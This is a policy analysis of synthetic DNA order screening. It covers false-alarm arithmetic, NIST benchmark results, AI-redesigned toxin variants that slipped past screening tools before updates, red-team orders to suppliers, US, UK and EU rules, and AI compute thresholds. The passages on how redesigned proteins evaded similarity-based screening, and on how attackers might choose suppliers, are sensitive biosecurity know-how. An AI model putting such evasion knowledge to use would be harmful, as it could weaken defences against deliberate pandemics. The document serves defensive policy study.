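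The numbers in this example are all hypothetical. Suppliers that screen orders receive 1,000,000 orders a year worldwide. Ten are malicious, another 2,000 contain sequences of concern but come from legitimate scientists, and the remaining 997,990 are harmless. The software misses 5% of the sequences of concern and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless orders. A specialist spends half an hour on each flag. Together, the specialist and the customer check stop 80% of the malicious orders that are flagged.

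The software would flag, on average, 9.5 of the malicious orders, 1,900 of the legitimate ones and about 19,960 of the harmless ones, or roughly 21,870 in total. Only one flagged order in 2,300 would be malicious. Reviewing them all would take about 10,900 hours, a year's work for six people. Reviewers would stop 7.6 of the malicious orders. The other 2.4 would go through, 0.5 because the software missed them and 1.9 because a reviewer approved them.

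The table compares this with a tool that flags more readily and one that gives fewer false alarms.

| | Starting case | More sensitive tool | More precise tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Flags per year | 21,870 | 41,910 | 3,910 |
| Hours of review | 10,900 | 21,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious orders filled, out of 10 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

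The more sensitive tool nearly doubles the work and stops one more malicious order every three years. Improving the customer check would be better in this example. If that check worked 95% of the time, malicious orders filled would fall from 2.4 to about 1, with no change to the software. The more precise tool would stop no more malicious orders by itself, but it would give reviewers over five times as long to look at each flag.

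Customer checks also account for most of the cost. IFP cites a study in which an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so the human check could take up a large part of a small supplier's profit.

The closest available figures to real-world performance come from Baum and colleagues, who ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and fragments that customers had ordered from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. About 96% matched nothing in the database. Without advance approval for the customer, the system would have refused 0.27%, mostly because they contained parts of a controlled or potentially pandemic virus. Thirty of the refusals, about one order in 5,000, were false alarms, all involving sequences missing from the main public database. At current order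 volumes, that rate would produce about four wrong refusals a day worldwide, alongside about 50 correct matches from legitimate laboratories.

These are very good results, though they come from the system's own developers. They are also better evidence about false alarms than about misses. The team found no false negatives among the controlled sequences in its sample, but the sample consisted of ordinary orders, and ordinary customers don't try to hide what they are buying.

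### NIST's benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured both kinds of error under controlled conditions. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) tested six tools on 999 unlabeled fragments, each 200 nucleotides long. About half came from regulated bacteria and viruses, and the rest from organisms not known to cause disease. Four developers ran their own tools, and NIST ran the other two.

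The six tools caught between 95.2% and 99.8% of the sequences of concern and wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.3% of the harmless ones. All six matched NIST's classification on 92% of the fragments, and a majority vote would have classified every fragment correctly.

Most disagreements were about definitions. One tool passed a fragment from a dangerous bacterium because the fragment belonged to a gene for ordinary metabolism, while NIST's source listed the gene as contributing to disease. About half the false alarms came from a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* whose relatives can cause serious food poisoning. An earlier version of one tool produced many more false alarms, but the tool improved after its developers compared databases with the other tools' developers.

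Laird and colleagues proposed that suppliers should have to catch at least 95% of the sequences of concern and classify at least 75% of all the fragments correctly. Since half the test fragments are harmless, a tool that catches exactly 95% of the dangerous ones could wrongly flag 45% of the harmless ones and still meet the second mark. In the hypothetical market above, that would mean about 449,000 false alarms a year. A supplier would have strong commercial reasons to avoid such a tool, even though it would pass the test.

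The benchmark is also deliberately basic. NIST chose clear cases from known genomes, and it tested the developers of screening tools rather than the suppliers that use them, often with different settings. A high score is evidence that a tool recognises known threats, but weaker evidence of how a supplier would handle an unfamiliar sequence or a dishonest customer.

### Variants designed by AI

A Microsoft-led team tested four screening tools on unfamiliar sequences in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025). Working entirely on computers, the team used AI to redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins. They wanted versions with very different sequences from the originals that would probably fold into nearly the same shape, and so might still work.

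The screening tools had been built to recognise similar sequences, and thousands of the variants got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The team told suppliers and software developers about the problem before publishing, and the developers updated their tools. The updated versions caught considerably more of the variants, especially those most likely to work.

In a later laboratory study, researchers redesigned harmless proteins in a similar way to examine whether such variants would work. The results suggested that the AI tools of the time could not reliably make a protein that both kept its function and differed enough to get past the updated software.

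In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested the updated tools on fragments. They divided 5,505 sequences, nearly all AI-designed variants of proteins of concern, into about 700,000 pieces of different lengths. Two of the four tools reliably recognised variants from pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many and one gave too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

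This is reassuring about fragments, but it doesn't measure how many AI-designed variants escape screening altogether, because the researchers selected only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. They also warn that the current approach will fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins with little resemblance to known ones.

That warning has become more pressing. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (November 2026) that, because of AI agents, many current screening procedures may be inadequate unless they are updated further. All three work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds screening projects.

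The main long-term response is to screen for what a sequence does, regardless of what it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a May 2026 proposal, suggests starting with toxins because they are simpler than viruses, which have many interacting parts. It argues that because only a small fraction of possible proteins can do anything useful, software may be able to learn the patterns. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues knew of no such system that was ready for suppliers to use. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has also shown that it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could use the mark to trace a design's origin, but only if the designer had used a tool that adds one.

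### Testing the suppliers

Good screening software only helps if suppliers use it. Baum and colleagues cite a red-team test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments that together would have been enough to produce the 1918 influenza virus.

Baum and colleagues attribute this alarming result to suppliers being unable to see what the others were sending. A company could have followed its normal procedure and still contributed to the failure, so the result doesn't mean that 36 companies broke a rule. The test is better evidence for shared monitoring than for carelessness by any one supplier.

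IFP also draws on other tests. It acknowledges a heated debate over the methods of one 2025 study, but says that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. Its writers helped with one of these and reviewed evidence from two more. They also once had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions. Security is a good reason to keep the details of such tests private, but outsiders then can't judge how realistic the orders were or how many suppliers failed.

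Regular audits of suppliers' screening would help. Many of the larger suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. In 2024, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the consortium audited a company's screening only when the company joined.

### Do 80% of suppliers need to screen?

In a June 2026 essay, IFP argues that screening will meaningfully reduce the risk once about 80% of suppliers check both their orders and their customers. The usual objection is that one careless supplier undoes the others' work. IFP replies that an attacker may not know which supplier is careless, and that a wrong guess could lead to a police visit.

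The essay compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did.

The 80% figure comes from a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. In it, a simulated attacker may give up before ordering anything. Otherwise, the attacker chooses a supplier and gets the DNA if that supplier doesn't screen or its screening fails. If the supplier refuses the order, it may alert the police, or the attacker may give up or try again. IFP reports that raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% has almost no benefit in the model, and that the benefits grow quickly above 50–60%.

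A simplified version shows which assumptions matter. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that screening works, and *q* the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, through arrest or discouragement. If the attacker picks suppliers at random and keeps trying until something ends the attempt, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

(1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *q*)).

The table takes *e* as 90%. In the last column, half of all attackers know of a supplier that doesn't screen, if one exists.

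| Suppliers that screen | Half of refusals end the attempt | One refusal in ten ends it | Half end it, but half of attackers know where to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% succeed | 98% | 95% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% | 85% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% | 72% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% | 18% |

These numbers support IFP's claim that patchy coverage provides little protection. 80% is not a special point in the table, and IFP itself calls it "more of a target than a threshold". In the first column, the last 20 percentage points of coverage reduce the attacker's chances about as much as the previous 30. The table leaves out people who never place an order because they fear being caught, and IFP's case relies heavily on this deterrence.

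As the second column shows, a persistent attacker will usually succeed even at 80% coverage if suppliers rarely report suspicious orders or the police rarely follow up. The comparison with LoJack is weaker than it looks. Car thieves steal repeatedly and want to stay out of prison, so a small risk on each theft adds up. Someone planning a single mass killing may care less about being caught afterwards, but still needs to avoid being caught beforehand.

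It may be hard to keep attackers from learning which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, since such a list helps attackers narrow their search. But buyers who must use a certified supplier, as federally funded scientists in the United States soon will, need a way to find out which ones are certified. A mandate that covers a whole country reduces this problem, because attackers then have to assume that any supplier there may screen.

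IFP's 80% target is a percentage of companies. That is more relevant than the share of DNA synthesis they handle, because an attacker can choose a small company as easily as a large one. The consortium had 34 members in late 2024, equivalent to about 17% of the roughly 200 gene suppliers, though some non-members also screen. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that consortium members already handle 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, but this doesn't mean the target has been met.

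The published results cover only gene-length DNA bought by mail. In their November update, Monrad and colleagues wrote that gene-length screening was no longer enough by itself because of new methods for assembling genomes from short fragments. They still think the overall plan is right, and are responding by working on shorter fragments and benchtop machines. But the update came only five months after the essay, which suggests that a coverage target for one product can go out of date quickly.

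The case for broad, mandatory coverage is therefore stronger than the case for any particular percentage. IFP's model is available on request, but the essay doesn't give the probabilities behind its curve, so readers can't easily check how much the result depends on them.

### Machines and other routes

王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about benchtop synthesizers already in use, since the new American screening policy applies only to newly sold machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require either.

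IFP replies that few laboratories own these machines so far, and that building safeguards into new models is much easier than adding them to thousands of old ones. Screening needs little computing power. Baum and colleagues ran the supplier's side of SecureDNA on a $50 computer, but they stress that software alone can't stop someone who controls the machine. The hardware must be unable to start until it receives an approved result. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), points to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged manufacturers to check who is buying the machines, with the aim of creating several layers of control. Progress has been slow, perhaps because no one is responsible for the work. Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

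Gronvall's broader objection is that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. IFP largely concedes this. Its research found that live pathogens are a chokepoint comparable in importance to DNA synthesis, because modifying an existing organism is far easier than building one. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on pathogen collections, contract laboratories and automated laboratories that run experiments for customers.

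This weakens the claim that nearly every route passes through DNA suppliers, but screening could still be worthwhile if it closes an easy route at low cost. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would prevent £3.50 of harm for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is, which nobody knows with much confidence.

Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but would put more resources into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that also help against natural outbreaks. IFP agrees that these are the long-term solution, and supports screening mainly to gain time while governments build them. Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority if technological advances made it much less reliable.

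## How DNA screening became a binding rule

Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders before any government asked them to. The industry had largely designed the screening duty, and officials slowly added the parts it lacked. The first American rule with outside checks and penalties came on 5 November 2026, and it applies only to buyers with federal research money.

### From industry practice to guidance

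In the mid-2000s, private developers wrote screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily, according to Epstein and colleagues. In 2009, several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen both orders and customers. This was the industry's main contribution to the later rules, because officials could require something that competing firms were already doing and knew companies could afford it.

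AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* recounts that HHS issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010. According to ASPR, the guidance covered double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers usually sell whole genes, and set the screening length at 200 nucleotide pairs. It also recommended that sellers keep records for at least eight years. Nobody checked whether sellers followed the guidance, and there was no penalty for ignoring it. Consortium members would have had to change little to follow it.

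By October 2023, when HHS revised its guidance, the original no longer covered the whole market. Laboratories could buy DNA through resellers or make it on a benchtop machine, and they sometimes passed it on to other laboratories. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended the recommendations to customers, resellers and machine makers, and asked all of them to keep records when a sequence of concern changed hands. HHS also made the broader definition of a sequence of concern a long-term aim, but did not specify which sequences suppliers should start flagging the next year. The revision still included no way to verify compliance and no consequence for failing to comply.

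### A condition on grants

The binding rule on DNA screening came through AI policy. The forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework to reduce the risk of people misusing advanced models. The White House published the framework in April 2024. Its purchasing condition for federal grantees covered every type of synthetic nucleic acid, including RNA and single-stranded DNA, according to *For Customers* from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

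Verification was the weak part, because a supplier qualified by stating that it complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a few sentences long, in which the company "self-attests" and promises to update the statement if anything changes. Suppliers also chose their own screening software. They were supposed to apply NIST standards "where available", according to the Center for Health Security, but NIST had not yet set a pass mark. Two suppliers could therefore make the same statement while one used much weaker software.

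Parts of the framework, including the purchasing rule, took effect on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Stricter terms were due in October 2026. The screening length would fall to 50 nucleotides, and machine makers would have to start screening sequences as well as customers, according to the center's *Key Policies*. The framework did not last until then, because on 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

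The order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, in a passage that Rutgers quoted for its researchers. PolicyRisk's *Crackdown* explains that future life-science grants would have to include enforcement terms, and AEI adds that the order asked for a strategy on privately funded work. The 90-day period ended on 3 August 2025, and the replacement came 15 months later.

During the wait, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which brings together researchers, companies and officials, sent the government useful advice on an enforceable framework. EBRC (2025) separated the parts that agencies could enforce at once from those that still needed measurable standards. Meanwhile, suppliers and universities had to plan around a framework that the government had promised to replace, so they had little reason to invest in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation,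 an advocacy group, had warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). It wanted Congress to put the requirement into law, along with a process for updating the technical details without a new statute each time.

### The letter to Congress

When the replacement was ten months overdue, supporters of screening appealed directly to Congress. They published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

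The signatories of the letter, which FAI helped organise, asked Congress to pass a law in the current session requiring screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA and by those that make the machines that synthesise them. Sellers would check the sequence and the customer before shipping. They would also record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check, including one assembled from harmless-looking pieces. The signatories also encouraged states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that their laws don't conflict.

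Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, as did the head of Microsoft AI and Meta's chief AI officer. They gave up little by signing, since the duties would fall on a different industry. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are better evidence that the duties are workable. Signers from that industry include the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and James Diggans, who works for Twist and chairs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

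The signatories wrote cautiously about AI, calling the evidence on present-day biological threats "genuinely mixed" and saying that support for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. This probably helped them recruit people such as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, which is sceptical of the industry's claims. Several scientists with long records in biosecurity also signed, including Kevin Esvelt and David Relman.

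The letter is about half complete as a policy ask. It specifies a named body, covered parties, duties and a deadline, but no screening length, outside check or penalty. The organisers could reasonably leave those details to the bills already before Congress.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through a share of someone else's grant, to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from "Adherent Suppliers".

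Suppose a federally funded university laboratory orders a gene in late 2027. Its purchasing office picks a supplier from a public list that HHS keeps in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and submits the sequence to a NIST-verified screener, as it must for any order of 50 nucleotides or more. If the screener flags the order, it reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. The supplier keeps its screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years, the same period HHS recommended in 2010.

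NIST's role is the largest change from the 2024 framework. It will write the standards, maintain the list and the algorithm that determine what counts as a sequence of concern, and red-team both screeners and suppliers. 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress.

The reporting rule could flood investigators with false alarms if NIST designs it badly. In the hypothetical market described earlier, only one flagged order in 2,300 was malicious. If screeners passed on every flag, investigators would spend nearly all their time on legitimate scientists and might stop reading the reports. NIST can still prevent this, because it also has to standardise the timelines and procedures for reporting.

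For benchtop synthesizers, the policy requires controls on the machine as well as screening of the buyer. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

A buyer who breaks the rule faces much the same penalties as under the July policy on risky research: lost grants, up to five years of ineligibility and possible liability under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university has a strong reason to block other suppliers in its purchasing system rather than rely on each laboratory to remember the rule. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

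The US government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. The policy has already replaced the 2024 framework, but the relevant parts of the voluntary 2023 guidance stay in place until full implementation. As of December 2026, the policy is binding, but its main purchasing requirement has not yet taken effect.

### What the policy leaves open

Private buyers are the largest gap. Officials are supposed to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nothing in the text enforces this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker is unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy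 will protect the public mainly by influencing how suppliers screen orders in general.

NIST may also lack the money, because its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Endy thinks NIST has a great deal to do in a short time. If NIST has not verified any screeners by the purchasing deadline, no supplier can qualify, and the government will have to either delay the rule or stop its own scientists from buying DNA.

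A later administration can revise or drop the policy, as happened with the 2024 framework. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which helps keep the technical standard current but does not protect the policy from a President who opposes it.

The public list of suppliers also works against Monrad and colleagues' goal for 2030 that an attacker shouldn't easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

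### Two bills for everyone else

The Cotton–Klobuchar bill (S. 3741) and its House counterpart (H.R. 10197, dated 31 August 2026) would also cover private buyers. The table compares the Senate bill with the policy now in force.

| Provision | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers whose orders count | Those with federal life-science funding | Anyone in the United States |
| Shortest order screened | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
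| Outside checks | NIST verifies screeners and red-teams screeners and suppliers | Commerce audits and red-teams suppliers; NIST tests screening methods |
| Companies that resell DNA | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Benchtop machines | Must refuse unauthorised jobs | Makers and resellers must screen; no rule on the hardware |
| Reports to authorities | Required for flagged orders | No stated duty |
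| Records | At least eight years | No stated duty |
| Who pays for a breach | The buyer, through lost funding | The seller, through damages of up to $750,000 |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

The pending Senate bill is broader than the executive policy that followed it, but less complete in some respects. It does not require suppliers to keep records, which is surprising because that was half of what the open letter requested. Commerce could perhaps require records as part of a screening protocol, though a supplier might challenge that. The bill also leaves a gap for DNA resellers, because it defines a covered provider of DNA as someone who "synthesizes and sells" it, whereas its definition for machines expressly includes resellers.

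The bill would also let Commerce, or an independent organisation it chose, run a system for detecting orders that a customer had split between several suppliers. Officials could use a fast procedure to add a sequence to the list provisionally, and members of the public could propose additions. A supplier with an ambiguous result could ask the government for help.

The official title of H.R. 10197, as listed on PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, describes a bill to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The mention of foreign commerce suggests an interest in exports. The Senate bill, S. 3741, is weak on exports because it would not cover an American company that sold only to customers abroad. By contrast, *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), had proposed standards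 for suppliers based in the United States as well as those that ship to it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks each bill has strengths and wants Congress to merge them. Its preferred version would keep the Senate bill's one-year deadline for regulations and its review every two years. It would also cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which S. 3741 does not mention.

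Neither bill has left committee. PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th)* shows the Senate bill with the Commerce Committee, and the House bill went to Energy and Commerce. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for enactment early in the next one. The letter's request for action "this session" has almost certainly failed.

H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has gone further than the other bills but is also the weakest. It would have NIST convene a consortium of public and private members to develop voluntary standards. The House passed it in July 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, and it is now in a Senate committee, according to Modern Action. The bill could still help the November policy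 because, as introduced, it authorised $5 million a year for NIST, according to Congress.wiki.

A merged federal law would also have to address state laws. An August 2026 opinion piece in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, praised California's Assembly Bill 1864 for seeking similar requirements but warned that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. S. 3741 replaces voluntary federal guidelines but has no clause on preemption (federal law displacing state law), so state rules could continue alongside it.

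### Rules in other countries

British guidance applies to more people than the American policy but has less force. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers all users and providers operating in the country, whoever pays for the work. It builds on existing laws against misuse, but as guidance it creates no new penalty for suppliers that don't screen. It covers private laboratories, which the November policy does not, but private laboratories in either country face no penalty for buying from a supplier that doesn't screen.

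The European Commission has proposed legislation, the Biotech Act, that would place screening duties on companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids or synthesis machines in the European Union. If the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, it will apply directly in every member state, without depending on research grants. This makes it more like S. 3741 than the November policy.

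Hopkins discusses New Zealand's efforts alongside these two, and argues that American rules may spread screening abroad through trade instead of diplomacy. A foreign company that wants to sell to American grantees will have to qualify as an Adherent Supplier, and may find it simplest to screen all its orders. A small country that imports much of its synthetic DNA could benefit without passing a law. The effect will be weaker on suppliers with few American customers, which may include many in China.

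### Why it took sixteen years

Between 2010 and 2026, the basic duty hardly changed. Sellers were to check the sequence, check the customer and keep records. The delay came from finding someone with the power to require these steps and a way to tell whether sellers had taken them.

HHS could advise private companies, but it had no general power to make them screen. Congress could have granted that power, and members introduced bills to do so. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 would have required HHS to issue binding regulations, but Congress Docket shows no movement after the bill reached a House subcommittee that July. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles. Administrations could have used grant conditions for screening all along, but none did until 2024.

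Officials also had no agreed way to test screening tools, so a mandate would have required little more than owning some software. An earlier request for a benchmark would probably have produced one sooner, even if earlier tools could not have handled 50-nucleotide fragments well. NIST published its first benchmark within about two years of the 2023 executive order on AI, which had asked it to work on screening standards.

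More likely, nobody in power felt much urgency. The large suppliers were already screening, and no one had used synthetic DNA in an attack. Epstein and colleagues describe the whole history as a series of reactive steps. Voluntary practice may have slowed the law down by making the problem look solved, though it also supplied most of the law's content. Then AI gave politicians a new reason to act on an old proposal that was detailed enough to use.

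### Did the industry write its own rule?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Hopkins treats it as a real risk for DNA screening, and there are grounds for suspicion. The Office of Senator Cotton lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the companies endorsing S. 3741. Another endorser, Aclid, sells screening software, so a mandate would bring it customers, and its founder co-authored the NIST benchmark study.

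Companies that already screen have asked for a level playing field for many years, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The request is fair, but a large company that wanted to burden small competitors would make the same one.

Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that uniform standards would guard against capture. They expect the costs to be modest, pointing to free tools. This is persuasive for the software, since a new company can use a free system such as SecureDNA instead of building its own, but less persuasive for customer checks, which account for most of the cost. The November policy helps somewhat by letting suppliers and vendors meet the requirements jointly, so a small firm doesn't have to do everything itself.

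Capture could also produce a rule that is too weak. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Senate bill for setting standards "already implemented by many leading US biotech firms". That is good evidence that companies can comply, but the red-team test with the 1918 influenza virus suggests that a law copying existing practice would achieve little. The November policy goes further than what the consortium's members had promised one another, particularly in allowing outsiders to test them with fake orders.

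The industry's influence will depend partly on NIST's budget. If the agency can't afford its own specialists, it will have to rely on specialists from the companies it tests, and S. 3741 already directs Commerce to consult industry experts on the list of sequences of concern. Some of this reliance is unavoidable because the companies know the subject best. Publishing the pass marks and overall failure rates, without naming suppliers, would let outsiders judge whether the standards were too easy while giving attackers little help.

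## Compute thresholds for AI models

A compute threshold is a number, so applying it doesn't require the forecasts that dual-use oversight does. Two officials with the same training records should agree on whether training a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though they may still disagree about whether the models above that threshold are the dangerous ones.

### Estimating training compute

The 6 in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

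The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half the usual American one of 10²⁶.

An outsider who doesn't know a model's parameter and token counts can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. Suppose 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run at 40% of that speed for 70 days. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for about 6 million seconds, or roughly 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

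Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article co-written by the compute policy researcher Lennart Heim, notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of data. They leave out test runs and fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. The EU counts everything that goes into improving the model before release, including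 fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other substantial modification.

These choices can determine whether the law applies. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model exceeds the threshold in the House bill, but it would fall below the same threshold in a law that counted only pre-training.

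### Why the number appealed to lawmakers

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will need, because it has to secure the chips. It finds out what the model can do only after training, and sometimes long after. A compute threshold therefore lets a government attach duties to a model that doesn't exist yet. The EU AI Act does this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

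Heim and his co-authors list several other advantages. Training a leading model requires a great deal of compute, and an inspector can check the amount afterwards. Compute also tracks performance. According to scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out academics and small companies. If each chip in the example above costs $2 per hour, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

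The nearest equivalent to a compute threshold in biosecurity is the minimum length for screening a DNA order. Both use something easy to measure as a proxy for something harder to measure. Better techniques weaken both, because they let people do more with shorter fragments or less compute.

### Where governments drew the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. All three use the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as the order, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

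Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote a broad discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The AI company Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal in June.

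| Measure | Status | Compute line (FLOP) | Other tests | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government on training, security and red-teaming |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Enacted | 10²⁵ | The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model and reduce risks |
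| California SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | 10²⁶, or 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million | A safety plan and the ability to shut the model down |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Enacted | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | Public reports, and a safety framework from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Enacted | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California |
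| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Enacted | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million, with a higher tier above $500 million | Federal oversight and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | In committee | 10²⁶ | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending | Public reports; audits for large developers; outside verification for very large ones |
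| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Company proposal | 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Testing, risk reports and independent evaluation |

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* is the source for the revenue tiers in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are based on a developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each tier's duties add to those of the tiers below.

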